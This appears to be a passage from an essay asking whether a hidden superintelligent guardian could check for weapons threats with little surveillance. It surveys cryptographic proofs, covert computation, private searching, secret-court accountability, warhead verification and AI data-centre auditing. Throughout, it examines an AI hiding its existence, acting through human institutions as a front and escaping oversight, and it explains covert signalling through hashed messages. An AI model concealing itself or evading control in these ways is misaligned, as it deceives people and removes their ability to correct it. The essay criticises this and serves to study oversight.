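Written proofs are ideal for a hidden guardian because the prover doesn't need to know who will check her proof, or when, or whether anyone will. A guardian she has never heard of can check it and be as sure of the result as her customers are.

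### Proofs meant for one recipient

A prover can address a proof to one recipient so that it convinces nobody else. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a proof designed to leave a "hidden verifier" unconvinced, meaning someone who wants to act as a verifier without the prover's permission. The prover proves to Bob that "either the claim is true, or I am Bob". Bob knows that he didn't write the proof himself, so he concludes that the claim is true. Anyone else who sees the proof has to consider that Bob might have written it, even if the claim is false.

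The trick is a commitment that only Bob can change afterwards. Take the same small numbers as before, and let Bob's secret key be 3 and his public key 2³ = 8. The prover picks two numbers, u = 4 and r = 5, and computes the commitment

c = 2^u · 8^r = 2⁴ · 8⁵ = 2¹⁹,

which leaves 3 modulo 23. She hashes the commitment together with her first message and adds u to the result to get her challenge. Since she fixed u before she knew the hash, she can't steer the sum.

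Bob can, because he knows that 8 is 2³. The numbers u = 7 and r = 4 give the same commitment, since 2⁷ · 8⁴ is also 2¹⁹. To forge a proof, he chooses the challenge 4 and the answer 9, and works backwards to the first message, 8. He then hashes this message with the commitment, 3. If the hash is 8, he needs u to be 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. He therefore opens the commitment as 7, and the forgery passes every check that a genuine proof would.

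Jakobsson and colleagues suggest using such proofs in elections. A voting centre could convince a voter that it had counted his vote, but a coercer who saw the proof would learn nothing from it. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues extend the idea to group chats in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*. Every member of a chat should be able to tell who wrote a message, but nobody should be able to prove it to outsiders later.

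A designated proof works less well against an observer who can see what Bob does. If a guardian has watched his computer all day and knows that he forged nothing, it can rule out the second half of "either the claim is true, or I am Bob" and conclude that the claim is true. Jakobsson and colleagues consider a milder version of this problem, in which everybody trusts Bob never to forge a proof. They encrypt the proof so that only Bob can read it, but that won't stop a guardian that can see his screen. They explicitly exclude attackers who control Bob completely, reasoning that such an attacker has in a sense become Bob. So people can keep a proof from convincing a guardian that watches little, but not one that watches nearly everything.

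### What people would publish anyway

A hidden guardian can read any proof that people publish, but it can't choose what they prove. For example, users of the cryptocurrency Zcash can attach a zero-knowledge proof to a payment, which lets strangers confirm that the payer had the money and didn't spend it twice, without seeing who paid whom or how much. A guardian could check those proofs too, but learning that the accounts balance would be of little use in finding a weapons laboratory.

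People mostly publish proofs to help them sell something or to satisfy a rule, and the proofs required by rules could be more useful to a guardian. Suppose a law required every company that makes DNA to order to publish a proof that it had compared each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If 95 out of 100 companies complied, the guardian could reduce its surveillance by concentrating on the other five, without having to ask anyone for a proof.

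The guardian would still depend on the lawmakers' list, which might omit the sequence it considered most dangerous. The law would also cover only companies the government knew about. The lone weapon-maker in Bostrom's worst case publishes nothing. So published proofs seem likely to cover a fair part of what a guardian needs to know about large, regulated organisations, but almost none of what it needs to know about individuals.

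### Taking part without knowing whether anyone else is

Another method lets two parties run a joint check while each remains unsure whether the other is taking part. *Covert Two-Party Computation*, by von Ahn, Hopper and Langford, starts from a standard example in cryptography, in which two people want to find out whether they like each other without risking embarrassment. An ordinary secure computation would reveal only whether the attraction was mutual. But von Ahn and colleagues observe that the example doesn't quite make sense, because suggesting the computation already reveals interest.

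In a covert computation, the two people hide the protocol in messages that look like normal conversation. To send the three bits 101, for instance, Alice drafts ordinary messages until she finds one whose hash begins with 101, which takes eight drafts on average. Bob hashes every message he receives. If Alice is only chatting, he gets random bits, and protocol messages are designed to look like random bits too. He can't tell the difference until the end, when the computation produces either a meaningful answer or more bits that look random.

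Von Ahn and colleagues also imagine an American and an Israeli agent who have infiltrated the same terrorist cell. Each wants to find allies, but asking a real terrorist to run a strange protocol could be fatal. With covert computation, they discover each other if both hold the right credentials. Otherwise, neither learns that the other tried. A guardian could look for human confidants in the same way.

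The method hides whether someone is taking part, but not what the computation is. Both sides must know in advance which function they will compute, which role each will play, and when to begin. They don't have to arrange this privately, since a published rule might set the start at, for example, the first message after five o'clock, and anyone interested can follow it without saying so.

This creates a difficulty for premise 2. In the simpler of von Ahn and colleagues' two protocols, only one party receives the answer, and the other can't tell even afterwards whether the first took part. A laboratory could run its half at five o'clock every day and never find out whether a guardian was taking part. It would have to know the claim and think that somebody might be checking it, but it wouldn't have to know that anybody was. Tegmark's protector god, which can tolerate rumours of its existence,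 might be able to use such an arrangement.

However, the simpler protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules. A laboratory with something to hide could prepare a false computation that always reported a clean result. Cryptographers usually prevent this by requiring each party to prove that it has followed the rules. Von Ahn and colleagues can't require such proofs, because a valid proof would reveal that a computation was under way.

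Their second protocol deals with cheating differently. It releases the answer in small pieces, and once either party breaks the rules, everything that party receives is random. The cheat can't tell this apart from the other party's absence. But this version gives both parties the answer, so whenever the guardian learned something, the laboratory would learn that the guardian had taken part. If the result wasn't one they had agreed to reveal, the guardian wouldn't know whether the laboratory had run the program, so it couldn't treat the lack of an answer as a sign of guilt.

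Covert computation is also slow. Goyal and Jain report in *On the Round Complexity of Covert Computation* that every protocol then known needed a very large number of message rounds. A superintelligence might find a protocol with fewer rounds, but the laboratory would still have to run its half of the protocol on its real records.

### Searching for words that the searcher keeps secret

A guardian may care more about hiding its question than about hiding the fact that someone is asking. *Private Searching on Streaming Data* (Ostrovsky and Skeith, 2007) addresses this problem for intelligence agencies. An agency that wants to find messages containing certain words can't give the list to an internet company, because anyone who saw it would know which words to avoid. According to Ostrovsky and Skeith, agencies keep the list secret by copying all the traffic to a secure site, searching it there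 and throwing most of it away, so they collect far more than they need.

Ostrovsky and Skeith's alternative is to run the search where the data already are, with a program that conceals what it is looking for. Slightly simplified, it works as follows:

1. The agency prepares a table with an entry for every word in a dictionary. The entry is an encrypted 1 for each search term and an encrypted 0 for every other word. The encryption is randomised, so nobody without the agency's key can tell which entries are which.
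2. The company's computer takes each passing document and multiplies together the entries for the words in it. With this kind of encryption, multiplying the encrypted numbers adds up the hidden ones. The result is an encrypted count of the search terms in the document.
3. The computer then encrypts the document itself, which it stores as a string of ones and zeros. It writes an encryption of the count in place of each one and an encryption of 0 in place of each zero. If the document contains no search terms, the count is 0 and every part of the result is an encrypted 0.
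4. It multiplies the result into several random places in a storage area of fixed size. A document that doesn't match adds only zeros there, so it leaves no trace. The computer does the same work in either case.
5. The agency collects the storage area and decrypts the matching documents.

A small example shows the addition in the second step, using the Paillier encryption on which Ostrovsky and Skeith base one of their versions. The table might contain 38 for a search term and 118 for an ordinary word. Their product is 4,484, which is 209 modulo 225. With the key, 38 decrypts to 1, 118 to 0, and 209 to their sum, 1. Someone without the key sees only the three encrypted numbers.

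The company learns neither the search terms nor whether any document matched, even if its engineers take the program apart. The agency gets only the matching documents, up to the number the storage area can hold. The company can enforce part of this collection limit by refusing to install a program with too much storage.

With this method, the company knows that somebody is searching, because it has to install the program and run it on every document. The company's computer must also be able to read the documents, so the method wouldn't work on messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. It can handle only simple questions, such as whether a document contains any word on a list, or at least one word from each of two lists. A guardian would want to ask much subtler questions. As with Apple's photo matching, nobody can object to entries on a list they can't read.

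### A guardian behind a human institution

The internet company in that example would probably refuse a program from an anonymous sender. It might accept one from a government agency, and the guardian could be using the agency as a front. The same is true of the other methods that need people's cooperation. For example, an international health agency could ask laboratories to prove that they hold no dangerous pathogens. The laboratories would know that there is a verifier and what claim it is checking, and they would agree to the check without knowing that a superintelligence writes the agency's questions and reads the answers.

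A guardian in this position hides something different from one that only reads published proofs. It can hide its existence, its identity, or the questions it wants answered. If it hides its identity, people know somebody is checking but are wrong about who.

| Arrangement | Do people know that someone is checking? | Do they know who? | Do they know the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published proofs | They may expect readers | No | Yes, they chose it |
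| Covert computation | Not unless the protocol reveals a result to them | Not unless it reveals a result to them | Yes |
| Private stream searching | The company does | It may be wrong | No |
| Human institution | Yes | They are wrong | Yes, unless the institution hides it |

Premise 3 holds that a hidden guardian can't reveal itself or its questions. The health agency example shows that it can reveal some questions without revealing itself, because a question about pathogens raises no suspicion when it comes from an organisation that would naturally ask it. The guardian has to withhold only questions that no human institution would think of, such as one about a weapon nobody has invented yet. Designated proofs wouldn't keep the answers from a guardian that runs the agency from within, because it has become the recipient in the sense that Jakobsson and colleagues describe.

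The cryptography would work in this arrangement, and the guardian would collect no more than an open one asking the same questions. It is less clear whether the laboratories have consented, as premise 2 requires.

Onora O'Neill argues in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985) that deception rules out genuine consent, because people can't agree to or refuse a plan that someone is hiding from them. On her view, the laboratories have agreed to help a health agency but haven't had the chance to accept or reject the guardian's plan. Tom Dougherty reaches a similar result by different reasoning in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), arguing that deception invalidates consent when it conceals a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the person to refuse. He is writing about sex, but the reasoning applies more widely. If I let someone into my house only because I think he is a plumber, arguably I haven't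 agreed to let in a burglar.

Other philosophers think that this makes consent too fragile. Neil Manson's 2017 reply to Dougherty denies that a hidden deal-breaker invalidates consent, because people can be mistaken about their reasons for agreeing to something and still know what they agreed to. If a woman lends money to a friend because he falsely claims to admire her novels, she has still lent him the money. By this reasoning, the laboratories did consent, since they knew exactly what they were proving and chose to prove it, though the guardian may have wronged them by lying.

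Courts have disagreed along similar lines. In *R v Richardson* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that patients had validly consented to treatment by a suspended dentist, because they knew who she was and what she was doing, and were wrong only about her qualifications. Two years later, in *R v Tabassum*, the same court upheld the conviction of a man who had examined women's breasts after leading them to believe he was medically qualified, because they had agreed to a medical examination and this wasn't one. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed evidence from an undercover agent whom a drug dealer had invited into his home for a sale. The agent had lied about who he was, but he saw only what the dealer was willing to show a customer.

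The *Lewis* reasoning is the guardian's best defence, since it too would see only what the laboratories were willing to show the agency. But unlike someone selling drugs to strangers, the laboratories have reasons to care who receives their answers. A health agency has a budget and a director whom governments can dismiss, and courts can overrule it. Laboratories that answer such a body have expectations about what will happen next, and those expectations are false if the real recipient is beyond anyone's control. This seems closer to *Tabassum* than to *Richardson*, because the laboratories are mistaken about the kind of check they have agreed to.

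The guardian's motives also matter. If it hides because it expects people to refuse a superintelligence, it believes that its identity is reason enough for them to refuse. A guardian that hides for another reason, such as to leave people feeling in charge of their lives, has a somewhat better claim that they would have agreed anyway.

Psychologists face a smaller version of this problem when an experiment would fail if the participants knew its purpose. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception in some of these studies, but researchers must explain the deception to participants as early as feasible and let them withdraw their data. A guardian that intends to stay hidden permanently cannot explain its deception to the people it watches or let them withdraw their data.

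## Limits a hidden watcher can place on itself

A hidden guardian could collect everything and still restrict what it does with the data. For example, it might search everyone's messages only for plans to build a weapon and delete the messages after a month. The senders wouldn't have to do or know anything for these limits to protect them.

### Drexler's design

*Security without Dystopia* describes a design for a government that wants to find planned hijackings, bombings or biological attacks. AI systems search data inside a secure boundary and report only specific threats. Human investigators outside the boundary may ask a limited number of permitted questions about particular cases. If they find substantial evidence of a serious threat, they gain access to more data, much as they might with a subpoena.

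One control is a query budget. If investigators could look up 100 people a day, they would need about 219,000 years to get through eight billion. But a single question, such as who attended yesterday's protest, could return a million names, so the system also has to filter the questions. Time windows seal older records, and can also withhold records while they are tactically useful and release them to overseers later. Sensitive searches need keys from several parties, and overseers can withdraw access after an abuse.

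None of these controls requires anything from the people whose data the system holds. They all take effect after the data have arrived, so they limit use but not collection. Limiting collection may be hard for this kind of search. *Submission to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, which addresses a US government watchdog, suggests that software for detecting terrorists might need data on innocent people to work properly. The software needs many examples of ordinary behaviour to recognise unusual behaviour.

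Limits on use can prevent real abuses. Garfinkel mentions that staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had a slang term, LoveInt, for looking up their partners and exes. A guardian has no partners or exes, so it would lack that motive. The American judge Richard Posner went further in a 2005 *Washington Post* article, arguing that computers can't invade privacy merely by sifting data, because they aren't sentient. This is less reassuring when the computer is a guardian, which can understand a letter and act on it whether or not it is sentient. People fear human readers largely because they can do the same.

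A hidden guardian would also have to play every role in Drexler's design, which separates the AI from the investigators and gives keys to several parties. If the guardian holds all the keys, requiring several adds no protection. It could divide itself into several AIs with a key each, but they would presumably share its goals and approve whatever it wanted.

Time windows are more promising, because the guardian can make them irreversible. It could encrypt each day's records with a new key and destroy the key after 30 days. If it had kept no copy and couldn't break the encryption, it could never read the older records again, even if its goals changed. A thief who broke in could read only the last 30 days of records. But the guardian could still collect more tomorrow or stop destroying the keys.

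### ThinThread

The NSA built a secret system that reportedly had a protection of this kind. By 2000, a team led by the mathematician William Binney had developed ThinThread, which looked for suspicious relationships among people. *The Secret Sharer* (Mayer, 2011) describes a plan to combine financial transactions, travel records, web searches and location data. ThinThread processed information as it arrived and discarded what was useless, whereas other systems sent everything to headquarters.

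Discarding data early reduces what an agency keeps, but ThinThread still took in a great deal. emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011), a blog post, quotes a former intelligence expert's remark to Mayer that ThinThread "picked up more Americans than the other systems". The program was meant for foreign communications, but it kept following a trail when it led into the United States.

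That was a legal problem because the NSA needed a warrant to monitor Americans' communications. A warrant required a known suspect, and the agency could hardly name one before searching the data. Binney's solution was to encrypt all American communications until a court issued a warrant. The system would flag patterns that looked suspicious enough to justify requesting one. Binney told Computer Weekly that the system also protected foreigners' data unless someone could show that the data were relevant to an investigation.

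Software can find patterns among people whose names are encrypted if each name always produces the same code, as phone numbers do under Pohlig–Hellman encryption. Hiding names this way might restrain human analysts, but it would do little against a superintelligence. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts are enough to identify one person among 8.6 billion if each fact halves the remaining possibilities. A phone's location at night and during working hours already provides many such facts.

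The NSA preferred a rival programme, Trailblazer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Binney heard rumours of a new domestic surveillance programme and became convinced that it used parts of ThinThread without the privacy controls. "They removed the protections, the anonymization process," he told Mayer.

Official records confirm only part of this story. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the Trailblazer and Thinthread Systems* (2004) shows that both programmes existed and that the Pentagon audited them. Kelly (2013) reports that leaked documents show that collection of Americans' email metadata (such as who wrote to whom) began in late 2001, and sees this as corroborating Binney. The documents support Binney's claim that the NSA was spying on Americans, but don't by themselves show that the agency used his software.

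The accounts of the encryption and its removal come mainly from former officials who had championed ThinThread. emptywheel's *Thomas Drake* notes that Mayer relied largely on interviews with Drake, a former senior NSA employee, Diane Roark, a former congressional staffer, and others with ties to the dispute. Type Investigations' *Obama's Crackdown on Whistle-Blowers* (2013) states as fact that the agency illegally turned programs created for ThinThread on Americans, but it also draws on the whistleblowers. Few other people were in a position to know, so this reliance doesn't make the accounts wrong. The whistleblowers also took a risk by talking. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) recounts that prosecutors charged Drake with espionage in 2010 for speaking to a reporter. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour.

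If Binney is right, the agency that controlled ThinThread stopped using its encryption, so nobody had to break it. The Americans whose messages it had protected couldn't object because they had never heard of it. They learned what had happened only because insiders talked, and a guardian working alone has no insiders. A guardian might be steadier than an agency whose leaders and priorities change after an attack, but people who don't know the guardian exists can't check whether its goals are stable.

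### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Garfinkel's talk mentioned that a watcher can prove it follows a rule without publishing the rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, explain how this could work for decisions made by computer, such as which tax returns to audit. Keeping the criteria secret stops cheats from adapting to them, but it would also let a corrupt official write a rule that happened to catch a personal enemy. Applied to tax audits, the method works roughly as follows:

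1. Before any returns arrive, the office publishes a commitment to its rule, A.
2. For each taxpayer, it publishes a commitment to her return, B, and a commitment to its decision, C.
3. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the return in B produces the decision in C.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and confirm that the office used the same A for everybody.
5. If a taxpayer challenges the decision, a court can make the office open the commitments and show the court the rule.

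The office can't aim the rule at a particular return if it has to commit to the rule before seeing any. It also can't secretly apply a harsher rule to one person. The proofs can show, for example, that the rule would give the same answer if the taxpayer's gender were different, but they don't show that the rule is fair or lawful overall.

Taxpayers can help check the inputs. The office could commit to an altered return and still give a valid proof about it, but if it opened B to the taxpayer alone, she could compare the contents with the return she sent. Nobody could check a hidden guardian's inputs this way, because the guardian would supply both the records and the proofs about them.

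Decisions that involve chance need a further safeguard, because a dishonest office could redo a random draw until it got the name it wanted. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining random numbers from several sources, much as the shop and the guardian could choose a challenge together. The office would commit to its own number in advance, the taxpayer would write one on her form, and a public source would announce a third. A hidden guardian couldn't ask anyone for a number, but it could use a public source, such as next month's lottery draw.

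The method also assumes that somebody has authority over the office. An official who doesn't want to open a commitment can refuse to, or can destroy the key. Kroll and colleagues reply that an oversight body could then punish the office and assume the worst about what it was hiding, but a hidden guardian has no oversight body.

### Secret court orders

In the tax example, people at least know that the office exists and has their returns. Surveillance of suspects is closer to a hidden guardian's situation, because it often works only if the suspect doesn't find out. American courts can order technology companies to hand over a customer's data, keep the order sealed, and forbid the company to tell the customer. In 2016 US law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 data requests covering 57,392 accounts. The federal judge Stephen Smith has complained that courts often forget sealed orders,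 so seals meant to be temporary become permanent.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) presents a way for the public to check this process while it stays secret. It uses a public ledger where participants can add entries but nobody can remove them.

1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it on the ledger, with the date on which the seal expires.
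2. The police send their request to the company. They also post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order, for example that both name the same email address.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the police's commitment, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to the data, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. Members of the public check the proofs and can raise the alarm if one is missing or invalid.
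5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment, and can then confirm that the order is the original one.

The courts also publish statistics. Each judge splits her figures into twelve secret shares and sends one to each regional appeals court, and these courts compute the national total together. A judge's figures stay hidden unless all twelve courts are compromised. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, slightly more than the federal courts have, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

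| Part of the process | What stays secret | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's order | The suspect and the data sought, until the seal expires | That an order exists, and when its seal expires |
| Police request | Its contents | That it matches an order |
| Company's reply | The data | That the company supplied only what the order covered |
| Statistics | Each court's own figures | The national totals |
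| The scheme itself | Nothing | The rules, the ledger and the keys for checking who posted what |

If a gang in a quiet district saw that the local judge had approved a surveillance order, it might guess whom the order concerned. The judge can therefore sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts. The police can also prove that their request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one, and checking that proof takes about a third of a second. The scheme can hide much about each case, but the public has to know that the process exists and where to find the ledger.

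Authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The scheme would have made this spying harder. A forged order has no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

But technology alone can't ensure that the ledger matches what happened. If the police send the company a different request from the one they committed to, the company can report them to the judge, and the police can report the company if it posts false entries. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post consistent lies. Frankle and colleagues then rely on the trial, where a judge can refuse evidence that lacks the proper entries. Surveillance for national security may never lead to a trial, so it may never face that check.

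A hidden guardian would be in the same position as the colluding police and company. It would make the request, approve it and supply the data, so no other party would see enough to contradict its entries. It also wouldn't need a trial if it could stop an attack by staging an accident.

### Opening a commitment years later

A guardian that can't prove its restraint today might try to prepare evidence for when it reveals itself. Suppose that in 2030 it posts an anonymous commitment, a 256-bit hash, on a public ledger. In 2050 it announces its existence and opens the commitment, revealing a rule that the guardian will search messages only for weapons of mass destruction and delete everything else within a month. The hash matches, so somebody had written this rule by 2030.

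However, the guardian might have posted other rules too. If a rule consists of ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to report ordinary crimes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. The guardian could commit to all of them in 32 kilobytes, far less than a typical photo. In 2050 it could open the one people liked best and never mention the other 1,023, which would look like random strings that nobody could connect with the guardian.

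A sincere guardian that had posted only the gentle rule would produce the same evidence. If people had thought the two kinds of guardian equally likely before the opening, they should still think so afterwards. The guardian also can't prove that it posted nothing else, because any random-looking string on the ledger might be one of its commitments. Signing its entries under a pseudonym would show that they had a common author, but the guardian could have used 1,024 pseudonyms.

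An agency in Kroll and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by publishing its commitments under its own name, so people can count them and demand that it open any extra ones. To gain the same benefit, the guardian would have to tell the public in 2030 that it existed, or at least that an unnamed watcher existed and would post exactly one commitment in a specified place. Even then, opening the commitment would show that the watcher had written down a rule, not that it had followed it.

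Delayed commitments work better for information with too many possible versions for anyone to commit to them all. Suppose the guardian had committed in 2030 to a long account of a plot it had just foiled, with names, addresses and bank transfers that no outsider knew. If investigators confirmed the details in 2050, people would have strong evidence that the author had known about the plot 20 years earlier. The guardian could therefore prove the extent of its surveillance more easily than its good behavior.

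### Whether unverified restraint matters

Restraint can benefit people who never find out about it. If a control stops an NSA analyst from reading his ex-girlfriend's messages, she is better off even if she never hears about his attempt or the control. A hidden guardian that ignores adultery and tax evasion spares people punishment and blackmail, even if no one can confirm that it ignores them. People who had to live under a hidden guardian would have good reason to prefer a restrained one.

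Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* opens with a passage from Franz Kafka that suggests what would still be missing. The people in it are convinced that the nobles who rule them administer the secret laws scrupulously, but they find it "an extremely painful thing to be ruled by laws that one does not know". People living under a hidden guardian wouldn't feel this pain because, unlike Kafka's people, they don't know they have a ruler. Any objection on their behalf therefore has to rest on something other than how they feel.

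The philosopher Philip Pettit offers one such objection in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this view, a guardian's restraint doesn't make people free if the guardian can drop it at will. Destroying the keys to old records helps a little, because the guardian gives up a power instead of promising not to use it. But Pettit's objection also applies to an open guardian that people can't control, like Tegmark's benevolent dictator.

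Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, even when the watcher is sincere. Frankle and colleagues report Judge Smith's observation that people can't appeal against a surveillance order they don't know about, while companies and police rarely want to. Judges who issue these orders therefore get almost no guidance from higher courts. A hidden guardian would get no complaints about its rules. It might predict many of the objections people would raise, but it would be the only judge of them, and nobody could point out one it had missed or wrongly dismissed.

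## What open verification can establish and what it misses

An open guardian can ask people to take part in a check and, according to premise 4, would then need to collect less. This claim is easiest to test where everyone knows who the inspector is and the host wants to pass. Nuclear arms control is one such case, and researchers are working on checks of this kind for the data centres that train and run AI.

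### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Inspectors can tally the deployed nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage. Before a country could claim credit for dismantling one, inspectors would want to be sure it wasn't a dummy, but no country wants to show foreigners how its warheads work.

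The traditional answer is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the machine might leak the measurements, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser note in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that nobody has proved that both sides could trust such a machine.

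*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed verifying warheads without ever measuring the secret information. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs to check, which gives him good reason to trust the tenth. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If Bob counts 740 marbles in each bucket, the bags match, but he doesn't know how many of the 740 came from a bag.

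In the warhead protocol, neutron detectors take the place of the buckets. Neutrons leave bubbles in them that people can count, so the detectors need no electronics that somebody could tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which in slightly simplified form is:

1. The two sides take a reference warhead at random from a site where the host has deployed its weapons. They seal it and the item under test in containers and bring both to the inspection site.
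2. They agree on a number, N_max, that every detector should show at the end.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions she will use.
4. The host knows the warhead's design, so he can calculate how many bubbles, N_exp, each detector will gain from a genuine warhead. He secretly preloads each detector with the difference, N_max − N_exp. Together the preloads form a negative of the warhead's image. He prepares two identical sets.
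5. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on which object.
6. A generator fires neutrons through each object. If both are genuine, every detector ends up with about N_max bubbles.

The 2014 design used 14 MeV (million electronvolt) neutrons and an N_max of 5,000. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to create 1,800 bubbles at one position, and enough to create 4,000 at another, where the metal is thinner. The host preloads 3,200 bubbles at the first position and 1,000 at the second, so both detectors finish at about 5,000. The inspector sees a uniform grey picture that she could have drawn herself, much as the simulator could write its own record of Schnorr's protocol.

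The counts vary by chance, and this variation could also reveal the secret. A random count of this kind that averages N typically differs from N by about √N, which is 71 for 5,000. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the 1,800 from the measurement would vary, by about 42. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could infer the 1,800 from that variation. The host therefore lets the preload vary at random too, so that the total varies by about 71 whatever the design.

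The inspector's random choice in step 5 is what catches a cheat. Suppose the host offers a fake that would produce 2,100 bubbles where the real warhead produces 1,800. He could preload 2,900 for the fake and 3,200 for the reference, and both would finish at 5,000. But if the inspector swaps the sets, the fake finishes at 5,300 and the reference at 4,700, and chance alone very rarely produces a difference of 300. The host can't know in advance whether she will swap them, so she catches him half the time. After n rounds, her chance of having caught him is

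1 − (1/2)^n,

which is 50 per cent after one round, 75 per cent after two and 96.9 per cent after five. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a set of slides, give the last figure as 95 per cent.

The inspector needs fewer repetitions when there are many warheads. Philippe and colleagues consider 25 items and one reference, for which the host prepares 26 negatives. If one item is fake, the negative made to match it has only a 1 in 26 chance of being paired with it, so a single round has a 96 per cent chance of catching the host. The protocol protects the host's secrets only if he follows it, because when he is caught cheating, the mismatched negative doesn't cancel out and exposes part of a secret image.

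### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations of a non-nuclear dummy containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten in concentric rings. The simulated inspection could detect lead substituted for the tungsten, or 543 grams missing from one part of the outer ring. With an N_max of 1,000, about 65 detectors were enough to catch the lead fake more than 99 per cent of the time, if the inspector accepted that 5 per cent of genuine items would need a second test.

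Neutrons of 14 MeV are less good at telling one kind of plutonium from another. In their slides, Glaser and Goldston propose adding slower neutrons. The slower neutrons distinguished a ball of weapon-grade plutonium in their simulation from one of the same size with a lower share of the isotope needed for bombs.

Philippe and colleagues later implemented the simulated protocol in hardware. They divided the image into a grid, put a non-electronic detector at each point, and designed an experiment to confirm that the proof works. They call it the first experimental demonstration of a zero-knowledge protocol that compares objects by neutron imaging.

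This is good evidence for premise 4. An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, which amounts to a use limit, while the neutron protocol is a collection limit. To compare the same two warheads, a hidden guardian would have to take the pictures itself, and would then have the design.

### Knowing that the reference is genuine

The protocol shows that two objects match, but not that either is a warhead. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, held a tabletop exercise on the protocol in September 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, conclude that it shifts the problem of authenticating a warhead elsewhere. Their related review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, notes that all the items the host has ever declared could match one another and still be equivalent to empty containers.

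Glaser and colleagues propose picking the reference at random from a deployment site. This is a sensible precaution because a country would take a large risk by putting dummies on its missiles, but it relies on military logic, not on the proof. The reference must also be present at every later inspection, so somebody has to guard it between inspections, perhaps for years, to make sure nobody swaps it.

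Marleau and colleagues also worry about honest mistakes. If an object is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the final picture. If the neutron generator failed to run at all, the inspector would see the entire secret negative. Smaller errors can accumulate over repeated counts. If a misalignment shifted one detector's average by 7 bubbles, the shift would go unnoticed in a single count, which strays by 71, but would stand out in the average of 1,000 counts, which strays by only about 2. A superintelligent inspector would presumably be very good at collecting such small pieces of information.

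One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before counting them, so the inspector learns how many are wrong but not where they were. The slides suggest another, which works like a commitment. The two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host then examines the detectors in private and, if he finds nothing secret, releases them for the inspector to compare with the photographs.

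Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can't repeat the test hundreds of times as a computer would. Marleau and colleagues still consider the inspector's late choice valuable for many kinds of inspection, because it builds confidence even while the host keeps control of the equipment.

### Checking what an AI data centre is doing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. One such tool is an enclave that examines a workload and reports only whether it complied with the rules. Another is recomputation, in which a trusted machine repeats part of the work and compares the results.

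Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a system for collecting the evidence that recomputation needs. Together with the checks that would follow, it would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world copy the traffic and compute its hash. The inspector receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
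2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed computing facility, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The facility repeats the computation and tells the inspector only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the declared model really produced the recorded output.

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

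1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1 per cent of requests break the rules, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. This chance doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles, so the inspector can check a small sample even of a very large operation. Sampling works well for detecting large frauds but is likely to miss a single event. If one request in a billion asked for help with a biological weapon, the inspector would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding one in 3,200 checks. A guardian that couldn't tolerate even one such request would have to check nearly every request.

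*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies recomputation to training as well as to finished models. The company records hashes during training, and an enclave later repeats individual blocks of the calculation, accepting small differences due to rounding.

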